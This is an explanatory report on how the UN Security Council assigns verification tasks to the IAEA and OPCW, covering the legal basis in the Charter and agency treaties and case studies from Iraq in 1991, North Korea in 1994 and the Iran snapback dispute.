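# Security Council Tasks Carried Out by Treaty Agencies, from the IAEA Iraq Action Team Onward

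## What it means for the Security Council to give a task to a treaty agency

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can order a state to give up a weapons programme, but it has no standing corps of inspectors to check whether the state has obeyed. It has repeatedly relied on two other organisations for that work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects the chemical industry. Both are treaty agencies, meaning that each was set up by its own treaty, not by the Council, and has its own member states, governing bodies, budget and staff.

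A Council task is work that the Security Council asks or assigns a body or its head to do. The Council gives the task by resolution or by presidential statement, which its president reads out on behalf of all the members. The practice took its modern form in April 1991, after the Gulf War, when the Council asked the IAEA's Director General to see to the removal of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The Director General set up the Iraq Action Team to do this.

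### How the Council decides

The Security Council has fifteen members. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. An abstention is not a veto, according to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, so a permanent member can let a resolution pass without supporting it. A presidential statement needs no vote, but by custom all fifteen members must agree to it.

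UN member states have promised in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The strongest of these decisions come under Chapter VII. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order sanctions or, if those fall short, military action. The Council used Chapter VII in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the ceasefire terms for Iraq. The resolution passed by twelve votes to one; Cuba voted against it but had no veto. In the resolution, the Council "decides" what Iraq must accept but "requests" the help of the Director General of the IAEA, which is not a UN member state and made no promise under the Charter.

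### How a treaty agency is built

The IAEA and the OPCW are organized in much the same way. All member states meet in a full conference. A smaller governing board directs the agency between conferences, and a permanent secretariat does the work under a Director General.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a General Conference of all member states and a Board of Governors with 35 seats. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traced seven decades of argument over who should sit on the Board, which grew from 23 seats in that time. The outgoing Board designates some members of the next one, and the General Conference elects the rest. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) describes the designated members as the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Twelve member states cannot sit on the Board because they belong to none of the regional groups. The secretariat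 has about 2,500 staff from more than 100 countries, according to the IAEA's *The "Atoms for Peace" Agency*, and runs or supports laboratories in Austria, Monaco and Italy.

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes the OPCW's organs, which are the Conference of the States Parties, the Executive Council and the Technical Secretariat. Every party to the Convention is a member with one vote and cannot lose its membership. The Conference meets for a week each year, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General. In grave cases it can also take a breach to the Security Council, according to the OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties* page. The Executive Council has 41 members with two-year terms. It usually seeks consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. It needs a three-quarters vote to block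 a challenge inspection, which one member demands on another's territory.

Unlike the Security Council, neither governing board gives any state a veto. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. China and Russia voted against, but 23 of the 35 members voted in favour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The Council took up the matter on 27 October. China and Russia can veto any sanctions there, which is why Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic. A treaty agency can therefore reach a formal judgement that the Council could not have agreed on, but it cannot make the Council act on it.

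The United Nations lists the IAEA and the OPCW under "Related Organizations". The IAEA is often mislabelled as a UN specialised agency, a class that includes the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization. In the *1957 Agreement Governing the Relationship*, the United Nations recognised the IAEA as an "autonomous international organization" working under its own statute, and the IAEA Bulletin places it in a category "different from the specialized agencies". Specialised agencies are also autonomous, so the classification is little guide to the IAEA's independence. The IAEA differs from them in its direct link to the Security Council. The 1957 agreement obliges it to report to the Council any state that breaches its safeguards obligations, the commitments under which the agency verifies nuclear material.

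### Three ways to organise the work

The Council can create a body of its own, give the work to an existing treaty agency, or have the two work side by side.

When the Security Council creates its own body for a task, that body is a subsidiary organ, which the Council can reshape or abolish as it likes. Examples are the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles from 1991, and its successor from 1999, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council controls such a body's mandate and choice of experts, but the body has no members or treaty of its own to rely on. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, wrote for the Stockholm institute SIPRI that the Council dissolved the commission once it was no longer united in supporting it. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, Åke Sellström, a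 former UNSCOM inspector, blamed limited resources for the commission's inability to guarantee that Iraq was free of banned weapons. Ekéus and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, both argued for a permanent inspection body under the Council. The Council never set one up, and it closed UNMOVIC in 2007.

North Korea in 1994 is the clearest case of the Council giving a task to an agency alone. The United States and North Korea had agreed that the North would freeze certain nuclear facilities. At the UN *Security Council 3451st meeting* (1994), the Council's president read a statement asking the IAEA to monitor the freeze and report back. The agency already had a safeguards agreement with North Korea, and the Council created no new body.

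Treaty agencies have worked alongside UN bodies in several ways. In Iraq in 1991, the IAEA handled the nuclear work and UNSCOM handled the rest, but UNSCOM also designated the undeclared sites that nuclear inspectors could visit. When inspections resumed in 2002, the IAEA (2002) described itself and UNMOVIC as separate teams with distinct mandates that shared UNMOVIC's logistics. In Syria, the UN and the OPCW went further and formed a joint mission in October 2013. Its coordinator, Sigrid Kaag, reported to the heads of both organisations, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria.

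The Council can give a task to an agency's head or to the agency itself. In 1991 it addressed the IAEA's Director General by title. Ekéus treats this as a deliberate choice to give the task to the head of the agency and bypass its governing bodies, with the Action Team placed outside the department that ran ordinary inspections. The Council did the same in May 1994, when it asked the Director General to keep inspectors at a North Korean reactor (*Security Council 3383rd meeting*, 1994). By November of that year, it was asking the agency instead.

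### Why the Council asks, and what the agency risks

Using an existing agency saves time because it already has trained inspectors, laboratories and, often, a legal basis for working in the country concerned. On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons, and an advance team was in Damascus on 1 October. UNSCOM, by contrast, had to be built from nothing, and Resolution 687 gave the Secretary-General 45 days just to submit a plan for forming it. The IAEA's safeguards agreement with Iran took effect in 1974, more than thirty years before the Council first made demands about enrichment.

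Ekéus gives the opposing case, that the Council thought the IAEA unsuited to coercive inspections in Iraq because its conference and governing board could not adapt to that kind of operation, and because the work would involve knowledge of weapons design that could spread. He says the Council also wanted a body under its own supervision to be responsible for entering sites that Iraq had not declared. Ekéus ran the rival body, and his account is an argument for it. Still, the IAEA's record gave the Council reason for doubt, since routine inspections had missed Iraq's attempts at uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing, which the Action Team uncovered using wider powers from the Council. The IAEA then strengthened its ordinary safeguards, so a Council task can also leave an agency better equipped.

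The risks fall mostly on the agency's everyday work. A state that resents the Council may retaliate against the inspectors, whose access depends in practice on that state's cooperation. When the older UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, Tehran moved to suspend an inspection deal it had signed with the IAEA that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A year later, after the Board voted to report Iran, its ambassador in Vienna said the resolution had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility". Confidentiality is another concern. In November 2026, Iran wrote to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed the confidentiality of the agency's work, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring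 cannot proceed* (2026).

The Council is not the only cause of Iran's refusals. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and both attacked again from February 2026. Iran gives the attacks and the threat of more as its reason for keeping inspectors out, and the IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety in 2025. But the case shows how an agency can be answerable for a task it has no means to perform. The Director General told the Council in June, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that the agency could not say whether Iran had suspended enrichment or where its enriched uranium was.

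### The five parts of independence

For a treaty agency with a Security Council task, independence has five parts, and the word is too vague to be much use here unless they are separated.

1. The agency is free to refuse the task or to set terms. In 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted its own decision on Syria, with its own timetable, and the Security Council endorsed it later the same day.
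2. The agency controls its operations. In November 1994 the Council left it to the IAEA to take whatever steps "it may deem necessary" to monitor North Korea's freeze.
3. The agency controls its findings. The Iraq Action Team gave its technical results to the IAEA's Director General, who reported them to the Council without passing them through UNSCOM.
4. Its money and staff do not depend on one state. The OPCW had a trust fund of its own for Syria, separate from the UN's, although it still relied on a US ship, the Cape Ray, to destroy chemicals at sea.
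5. The agency can carry on under its own treaty if the Council task lapses. Iran denies that the Council's old resolutions still apply, yet IAEA inspectors visited its Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026 under the safeguards agreement.

An agency can have some of these without the others. In Iraq in 1991, the IAEA's Director General controlled the findings but could not choose which undeclared sites to inspect.

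### The main Council tasks since 1991

The Iranian entries in the table below involve a dispute over which Council resolutions are still in force. In 2015 Iran and six other states, with the European Union, concluded a nuclear deal, which the Council endorsed in Resolution 2231. Under the text printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran would end once it received a specified report from the IAEA. Under Resolution 2231's "snapback" provision, the earlier resolutions would return after a complaint by a party to the deal unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in 2025. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the resolutions lifted, five votes short of the nine required. Iran maintains that Resolution 2231 expired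 permanently that October and that all related restrictions ended with it, according to Iran International. The IAEA's Board has nonetheless instructed the Director General to report on the older resolutions.

| Date | State | Council text | Task | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | Iraq | Resolution 687 | Inspect and eliminate the nuclear weapons programme; plan long-term monitoring | IAEA Director General, beside UNSCOM |
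| 4 November 1994 | North Korea | Presidential statement | Monitor the freeze of nuclear facilities | IAEA alone |
| 8 November 2002 | Iraq | Resolution 1441 | Resume inspections with unrestricted access | IAEA, beside UNMOVIC |
| July and December 2006 | Iran | Resolutions 1696 and 1737 | Report whether Iran has suspended enrichment and related work | IAEA alone |
| 27 September 2013 | Syria | Resolution 2118 | Oversee the elimination of chemical weapons | OPCW, jointly with the UN |
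| 20 July 2015 | Iran | Resolution 2231 | Verify Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal | IAEA alone |
| 22 July 2016 | Libya | Resolution 2298 | Help Libya destroy its remaining chemical stocks abroad; report progress | OPCW, with help from member states |
| From September 2025 | Iran | Resolutions of 2006–2010, returned by snapback | Verify suspension of enrichment and related work, as before 2015 | IAEA alone; Iran disputes the legal basis |

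## The legal power to ask and to accept

For a treaty agency to carry out a Security Council task, the UN Charter must allow the Council to ask, and the agency's own treaty must allow it to accept. The Charter gives the Council great power over states but very little over organisations it did not create, so these tasks depend heavily on the agreements the IAEA and the OPCW have made with the United Nations.

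### What the Charter lets the Council ask

Article 25 of the Charter commits UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 29 lets the Council set up subsidiary organs, but it does not cover existing treaty agencies. To use one of those, the Council can turn to Article 41, part of Chapter VII, which lets it choose measures short of armed force. The article's examples are sanctions and the breaking of diplomatic relations, and do not include inspections. In the *Tadić* case (1995), however, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated these examples as illustrations only and found nothing in the article that limits the Council to measures carried out by states. On that reading, the Council can use inspections by an outside agency as an Article 41 measure.

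Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, if a member's obligations under the Charter conflict with its obligations under another international agreement, the Charter obligations prevail. *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* (Wood and Sthoeger, 2022) concludes that the obligations the Council imposes take priority over all other international obligations of states. A UN member therefore could not cite the IAEA's Statute as a reason to disobey the Council.

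Article 48(2) of the UN Charter links the Council to the agencies. It requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions directly and "through their action in the appropriate international agencies" (as reprinted in the 2009 United Nations yearbook). When the Council decides that a certain inspection must take place, each UN member with a seat on the agency's governing board has a duty to support the inspection there. If enough of them do so, the board approves the work and the secretariat carries it out. The agency has then acted on its own board's decision, and the Council has given orders only to states.

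The duty in Article 48(2) applies only to decisions, not to requests or presidential statements. It also leaves a small gap in membership, because the IAEA Statute admits states "whether or not Members of the United Nations", and a state outside the UN has not promised to obey the Council.

### Whether the Council can bind an agency directly

Lawyers disagree about whether the Council could skip this step and bind the organisation directly. The argument that it cannot rests on the Charter's wording, since Articles 25 and 48 are addressed to members and no treaty agency is a member. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in a 1980 advisory opinion about the World Health Organization, which did not include Council resolutions among the three sources of obligation it listed for an international organisation: general rules of international law, the organisation's own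 constitution, and agreements to which it is a party. Wood and Sthoeger call the Court's words cautious, and think it still uncertain how far customary international law applies to organisations. Daugirdas (2015) examines the wider question of which international rules bind organisations.

The opposing argument is that states bound to obey the Council should not be able to escape that duty by setting up an organisation that is not bound. The European Union's Court of First Instance accepted part of this argument in the *Kadi* case (2005), which concerned Council sanctions on individuals. It held that the Charter did not directly bind the European Community, which was not a UN member. But it also held that the Community's founding treaty obliged it to respect its members' Charter duties, because they could not have given it more power than they had themselves. On appeal in 2008, the Court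 of Justice struck down the European measure against Kadi for breaching fundamental rights, without claiming to review the Council's resolution.

The *Kadi* argument is weaker for an inspection agency. The European Community had taken over its members' powers over trade, and they could not fully apply sanctions without it. The IAEA's members have not transferred comparable powers to the agency. If it declined a task, they could still obey the Council, which could send a subsidiary organ instead. The view that the Council binds only states therefore seems better for the IAEA and the OPCW.

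The drafters of the IAEA's relationship agreement with the United Nations knew about the problem. In proposals that the United Nations (1956) circulated to its advisory committee on atomic energy, the United States wanted the new agency to have "due regard" to its members' obligations under Article 48(2) and to give the Council information and assistance. The World Bank had accepted a "due regard" clause in 1947. The final IAEA agreement kept the duty to help but left out the reference to Article 48(2). According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting* (1957), the committee approved the article on the Security Council after changing one phrase, with no recorded debate on how far the duty to help would go.

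### "Requests" and "decides"

The Council's choice of verbs, as in Resolution 687, mostly follows this division between states and agencies. Discussing a ceasefire resolution, Eran Sthoeger, a lawyer who advises on international law, told Responsible Statecraft that the Council uses "decides", with a clear reference to Chapter VII, when it wants to leave no doubt that a resolution is binding. Craig Martin of Washburn University argued that the word isn't essential and that a "demand" also creates an obligation. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice considered a resolution's terms, the discussions leading to it and the Charter provisions invoked, rather than relying on any one formula.

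"Requests" is harder to interpret because its force depends on who receives it. A Council request to the UN Secretary-General is in effect an instruction, since Article 98 of the Charter requires the Secretary-General to perform the functions that the Council entrusts to the office. No such article covers the heads of the IAEA and the OPCW, so a request to them has only the force that their agencies' treaties and agreements give it.

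The Council's choice of verb also matters for the inspected state. If the Council decides that a state must open its sites, inspectors gain a right of entry that they may not have had before. If it only asks an agency to inspect, inspectors must rely on the rights they already have, usually under a safeguards agreement.

### What lets the IAEA accept

The functions listed in Article III of the IAEA Statute do not include destroying a weapons programme. The agency can apply safeguards to an arrangement between states if the parties ask, or to one state's activities if that state asks. Article III.B.1 comes closest to covering disarmament, since it requires the agency to work "in conformity with policies of the United Nations" that further safeguarded worldwide disarmament. But this rule governs how the agency carries out its functions, and a strict reader could say that it adds no new ones.

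The 1957 relationship agreement, printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), is a firmer basis. Under Article IX, the agency "shall co-operate with the Security Council" by providing, on request, whatever information and assistance the Council may require to maintain or restore peace. The IAEA is a party to the agreement, so the duty binds it even on the narrow view of what can bind an organisation. The agreement also covers the Council because, as Wood and Sthoeger explain, the Council has no legal personality of its own, and its acts are acts of the United Nations.

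It is less clear how much freedom this leaves the agency, because nobody defined "assistance". Article V of the same agreement requires the IAEA only to "consider" a UN resolution that relates to it and, if asked, to report on any action taken "in accordance with the Statute". Together, the two articles suggest that the agency could refuse a method that its Statute does not allow, or propose another, but that refusing to help at all would be hard to defend.

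On its face, the agreement's confidentiality clause does not allow the IAEA to withhold information that the Security Council requires. The clause, Article II, protects secrets that states have given to either organisation, but "subject to the provisions of Article IX". Brazil's delegate proposed those words at the May 1957 meeting to clarify the text, and the committee accepted them without discussion.

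Under Article VII.F of the Statute, the Director General and staff also "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency". Article VII.B places the Director General under the control of the Board of Governors. The Council can therefore ask the Director General for help but cannot properly instruct the office. A request differs little from an instruction once it comes with a deadline, a list of sites and a duty to report to the Council. The best legal answer is that the Director General is then carrying out the agency's own duty under the 1957 agreement, and the Board can step in.

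Article XII.C of the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council. Article III.B.4 adds a duty to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. Neither article lets the Council assign work. In practice, though, a non-compliance report can lead to a Council task, so the Board may prompt a request that it later has to answer.

### The OPCW's tighter terms

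The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar provisions for taking a problem to the Security Council. Under Article VIII, paragraph 36, the OPCW's Executive Council must bring cases of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council. Article XII, paragraph 4, puts a similar duty on the Conference of the States Parties. Neither article gives the Security Council power to direct the OPCW.

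The OPCW signed a relationship agreement with the United Nations in October 2000. According to the OPCW, the Convention makes the Executive Council responsible for such agreements but requires the Conference's prior approval. The agreement, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001), deals with mostly the same subjects as the IAEA's but is more protective of the agency.

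| Matter | IAEA agreement, 1957 | OPCW agreement, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the Council | Must give the information and assistance required | Same duty, but only "within its competence" and under the Convention |
| UN disarmament policy | Must act "in conformity with" it | Must act "with due regard to" it |
| Council resolutions | Agency must "consider" them and report on request | Director-General takes them to the relevant organs and reports back on any action |
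| Briefing the Council | Director General may attend if invited | Director-General may attend if invited, "as duly mandated by the Executive Council" |
| Confidential information | Protection gives way to the duty to help the Council | Protection gives way too, but the duty itself is limited by the Convention |
| Cost | The two sides consult on the fairest way to pay | Separate arrangements for each case |

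The requirement for a mandate from the Executive Council probably matters most. An IAEA Director General can brief the Security Council with only an invitation, while the head of the OPCW needs the backing of member states. This gives the OPCW's members a say in what reaches the Security Council and a chance to delay it.

The agreement is stricter on the OPCW in one situation, when chemical weapons are alleged to have been used in a state outside the Convention or in territory that no party controls. The OPCW must then put its resources at the UN Secretary-General's disposal on request. This duty comes from the Convention's verification annex, so the members had already agreed to it when they joined.

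### Who accepts on the agency's behalf

The Council has addressed some requests to the agency's head by name. This lets work start quickly, because no board member can delay it or bargain over it. The agency remains formally free to refuse, but refusing becomes harder. The IAEA's Board controls the Director General and could forbid the work, but it would have to act to stop something already under way. If it does nothing, the agency has in effect accepted. A Director General who wanted to refuse would have to defy the Council without a supporting vote from member states. Ekéus may be right that the Council chose this route for Iraq because it avoided the agency's governing bodies, but from the agency's point of view, that is also what is wrong with it.

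The agency has a real choice when the Council asks for work and the governing board then decides whether to authorise it. The IAEA's Board can normally act by a simple majority of those voting, although the amount of the budget needs two-thirds. It can reject the request, narrow it, or add conditions. The Board gave such mandates for Iran in 2015 and again in November 2025, when its new resolution recalled the earlier decision (IAEA, 2025). That month the United States told the Board that it was "imperative" to give the Director General a "clear and comprehensive mandate" (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). The United States already regarded the Council's older resolutions as back in force, but it still wanted the Board's authority. One government's speech does not settle the law, but it suggests that even a permanent member of the Council saw value in the agency's separate consent.

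The weakness of this route is that the board meets only after the Council has made its request in public. The permanent members that agreed to the request usually have seats on the board as well. The board can legally refuse, but doing so is politically difficult, so an agency that wants to influence the task has to do so before the Council makes its request.

The board can also decide first and leave the Council to endorse its decision, as happened with the OPCW and Syria in September 2013. The board can then refuse by not adopting a plan, without having to turn down a Council request. If it does adopt one, it writes its own terms, and the Council can add binding obligations for the inspected state. This sequence gives the agency the most freedom, although powerful states can still negotiate the substance among themselves and bring it to the board. It also requires a board that can agree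 quickly.

### North Korea's freeze, 1994

In the North Korean case, the Council made its request in a presidential statement, without using Chapter VII, and the IAEA's Board then authorised the work. The dispute behind the request was two years old. North Korea had concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in January 1992, and inspectors soon found that its first report on its nuclear material did not match their own results. In February 1993 the Board deliberately avoided the term "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to refer the matter to the Security Council. It made that referral in April.

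The Council issued several statements over the next year, and North Korea objected to them even though they did not bind it. Its foreign ministry complained in a memorandum, which its ambassador circulated at the UN (Pak 1994), that the Council's statement of 31 March was "imposing unreasonable follow-on inspections". North Korea then unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon without the measures the IAEA had requested. This made it much harder for the agency to work out how much plutonium the country had made. In June North Korea left the IAEA. The agency held that the safeguards agreement was still in force, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon.

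On 21 October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva. North Korea would freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related plants and eventually receive light-water reactors in exchange. The deal gave the IAEA a role, but the agency was not a party to it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1995), Director General Hans Blix briefed the agency's members on 25 October and members of the Security Council three days later. He told the agency's members that a bilateral deal could not replace the safeguards agreement or take anything away from it.

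The Council adopted that position on 4 November, in a meeting that lasted five minutes. The US ambassador, Madeleine Albright, presided and read out a statement describing the freeze as a "voluntary measure" that went beyond North Korea's existing obligations. The Council then noted, "having received an oral report from the Director General", that monitoring the freeze was within the scope of the safeguards agreement. This was the most important legal point in the statement, because a presidential statement could not give inspectors a new right to enter North Korean sites. The right had to come from an agreement that North Korea had already signed. The IAEA had supplied the legal reasoning for monitoring the freeze before the Council asked it to do so.

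The Board met on 11 November and authorised Blix to carry out everything the Council had requested. It also told him to report periodically to the Board, and to the Council "as appropriate". Blix said the agency understood a freeze to mean no operations or construction at the five facilities, no reprocessing of the reactor's spent fuel in North Korea, and no maintenance or movement of material except under agency observation. He considered most of this ordinary safeguards work, with reporting to the Council as the main addition. A team that visited later that month confirmed that the facilities were idle and that construction had stopped.

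North Korea never accepted the IAEA's legal basis for monitoring the freeze, maintaining that the monitoring belonged solely to the Agreed Framework. It allowed regular safeguards inspections only at facilities outside the freeze. It let the IAEA install seals and surveillance, but refused measurements of liquid waste at its reprocessing plant and of the plutonium in the spent fuel. When its talks with the United States stalled in the spring of 1995, it saw little point in further technical talks with the agency either. Although the IAEA had a Council request, a Board mandate and a treaty right, its progress still depended on the talks between North Korea and the United States.

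The arrangement also held back the agency's older work. The IAEA wanted to check North Korea's first report on its nuclear material, as the safeguards agreement entitled it to, but North Korea insisted on waiting until much of the light-water reactor project was complete. The Council's statement had allowed for such a delay by asking the agency to act "following consultations" with North Korea. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), Blix reported that six rounds of technical talks had produced no agreement on preserving the records and other evidence needed for the check. The agency warned that without early agreement, it might permanently lose the chance to verify the report.

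The IAEA did carry out its 1994 task of monitoring the freeze, which its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes as a subset of the work due under the safeguards agreement. It kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002. But they were there to watch only five facilities, and North Korea could end even that when the political deal collapsed. On 12 December 2002 North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the frozen plants. The IAEA reported that the last inspectors to leave brought back to Vienna the metal seals that North Korean authorities had cut. After they left, no one was there to monitor the country's nuclear material.

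## Dividing the work: the IAEA and UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1998

In 1991, the IAEA had to find a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that its routine inspections had missed, while Iraq hid the evidence. Its task in North Korea three years later was to monitor five known facilities. The Security Council divided the search in Iraq between the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, and UNSCOM.

### How the resolutions divided the work

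The UN Security Council set out the nuclear terms in two paragraphs of Resolution 687. Paragraph 12 lists Iraq's obligations. Iraq had fifteen days to declare to the UN Secretary-General and the IAEA Director General the locations and amounts of everything it had that could serve a nuclear weapons programme. It had to place its weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium) under the IAEA's exclusive control. It also had to accept inspections, the destruction of its other weapons-related assets, and long-term monitoring.

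In paragraph 13 the Council asked the Director General to begin inspecting immediately, to submit within 45 days a plan for destroying or removing the prohibited items, and to carry out that plan within 45 days of the Council's approval. He also had 120 days to draw up a plan for ongoing monitoring and verification, the inspections that would continue after disarmament. Both plans went through the Secretary-General to the Council, which did not ask the IAEA's Board of Governors to approve either one.

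Paragraph 13 also required the Director General to base his inspections on Iraq's own declarations and "the designation of any additional locations by the Special Commission" (UNSCOM), so IAEA inspectors could visit an undeclared site only after UNSCOM had designated it. Paragraph 9 required UNSCOM to give the Director General "assistance and cooperation", but the Council did not define this help or say what would happen if the two disagreed about a site.

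The Council added detail to the arrangement over the next six months in three more resolutions, all adopted unanimously under Chapter VII. Their texts are in the *Report of the Security Council* (1995).

The 45 days allowed for disposal were far too short, so in Resolution 699, of 17 June 1991, the Council confirmed that UNSCOM and the IAEA could continue until they had finished. It approved the Secretary-General's plan for UNSCOM but only took note of Blix's letter on the nuclear work. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, former inspector Thorne (1992) nevertheless lists the resolution as approving the IAEA's plan. The difference probably mattered little, since the Council had confirmed the agency's authority to act.

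Resolution 707, of 15 August, followed Iraq's first attempts to conceal equipment. The Council demanded that Iraq give UNSCOM, the IAEA and their teams unrestricted access to any place "which they wish to inspect". Read alone, those words would have let the IAEA choose its own sites. But the Council let UNSCOM alone set the terms for inspection flights, including the IAEA's, and required Iraq to get UNSCOM's consent before moving or destroying any weapons equipment, even nuclear equipment.

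The same resolution banned all nuclear activity in Iraq except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. To end the ban, the Council had to find that Iraq had complied with the resolutions, and the IAEA had to find that Iraq had complied with its safeguards agreement. The Council could not make the second finding for the agency. The IAEA's Board had no part in directing the Council's task, but it could still act under the agency's own treaty, as it had on 18 July when it found Iraq in breach of the safeguards agreement.

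In Resolution 715, of 11 October, the Council approved both long-term monitoring plans, Blix's and the Secretary-General's. It decided that UNSCOM "shall" carry out the Secretary-General's plan, and requested Blix, as Director General, to carry out his own. The resolution also removed any doubt that UNSCOM would continue to designate additional sites, for flights as well as inspections. UNSCOM would provide Blix with expertise, logistics and information "by mutual agreement", so he could decline its help, but he had no equivalent say over its choice of sites.

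| Step in the nuclear work | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sites, equipment and material | Iraq, to the Secretary-General and the Director General | Resolution 687, paragraph 12 |
| Designate undeclared sites | UNSCOM | Resolution 687, paragraph 13; Resolution 715, paragraph 4 |
| Inspect | The Director General's Action Team, with some UNSCOM staff | Resolution 687, paragraph 13 |
| Take custody of weapons-usable material | The IAEA, with UNSCOM's help | Resolution 687, paragraph 12 |
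| Destroy equipment and buildings | The Action Team, which supervised Iraqi workers | Resolution 687, paragraph 13 |
| Fly over Iraq | UNSCOM and the IAEA, on UNSCOM's terms | Resolution 707, paragraph 3 |
| Analyse the results | The Action Team, for the Director General | The IAEA's own arrangements |
| Monitor in the long term | The Director General, with UNSCOM's help | Resolution 715, paragraph 3 |

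### The Action Team

Blix set up the Iraq Action Team on 15 April 1991, twelve days after Resolution 687. According to Thorne, it began with six people in an empty office. Maurizio Zifferero, the IAEA's deputy head for research and isotopes, led three senior professionals and two clerical staff. They had little information to work from: the agency had been inspecting the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad twice a year, but the areas Iraq had declared there took up not much more than a quarter of the site.

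The team's place outside the Department of Safeguards, which ran the ordinary inspections, affected its chain of command more than its staffing. It reported directly to Blix. In SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team*, Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, credits much of the success in Iraq to inspection leaders from outside the safeguards system. That does not fit the nuclear inspections very well. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first one, belonged to the Department of Safeguards, and Thorne, who led the fifth, had been one of its senior staff. Dillon and Baute, two later heads of the Action Team, write in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that the IAEA's own inspectors came mainly from that department.

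The team's ties to the rest of the agency allowed it to act quickly. Its first inspectors flew to Baghdad on 14 May, less than six weeks after the resolution. Thorne attributes this speed to the IAEA inspectors having worked together before.

Outside experts supplied skills the IAEA lacked. The agency's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) records 34 people from 20 member states on the first mission. Governments lent specialists in uranium enrichment and weapons technology. Other team members could deal with unexploded bombs and unsafe buildings, and the UN sent armed guards from New York. UNSCOM contributed one of its commissioners and a senior political officer, who went partly to learn from the mission.

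At Tuwaitha the inspectors found that every important building had taken a direct hit in the war. Iraqi staff helped them locate and measure the reactor fuel, some of which Iraq had moved during the bombing and buried in pits on farmland. The search for a secret programme went less well. Someone had stripped the wrecked buildings of equipment, and in places appeared to have wrecked them further after the air raids. The most useful clue came from another site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory but which had a much larger electricity supply than such a factory would need.

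From August 1994 the Action Team also kept inspectors in Iraq continuously, through its Nuclear Monitoring Group. The IAEA (1995) dates this presence from its twenty-sixth inspection, which began on 22 August. Member states again lent technical staff, and the Action Team's professionals took turns as the group's chief inspector. The same people therefore investigated Iraq's old programme and watched for a new one. This was sensible because a second visit to a factory can reveal evidence of both.

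The group visited sites without notice, interviewed Iraqi scientists at work, and tested air, plants and river water for traces of nuclear activity. According to Dillon and Baute, the whole country was subject to monitoring, and the Action Team decided which places to cover routinely. They say it also visited previously uninspected sites whose equipment could have been useful to a revived programme. The IAEA therefore seems to have had more freedom to choose sites for everyday monitoring than the resolutions suggest, although formal designation remained with UNSCOM.

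### A designated site in June 1991

The second inspection, from 22 June to 3 July 1991, was the first serious test of UNSCOM's power to designate sites for inspection. Soon after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. American specialists who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project examined the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that use magnetic fields to separate the uranium isotope needed for a bomb. Few people had expected Iraq to use this method because the United States had abandoned it decades earlier.

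Governments traced the equipment to a military camp, and UNSCOM designated the site. Iraq refused entry on 23 and 25 June. By the time it let the inspectors in, the equipment was gone. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at another camp, and Iraq again refused entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

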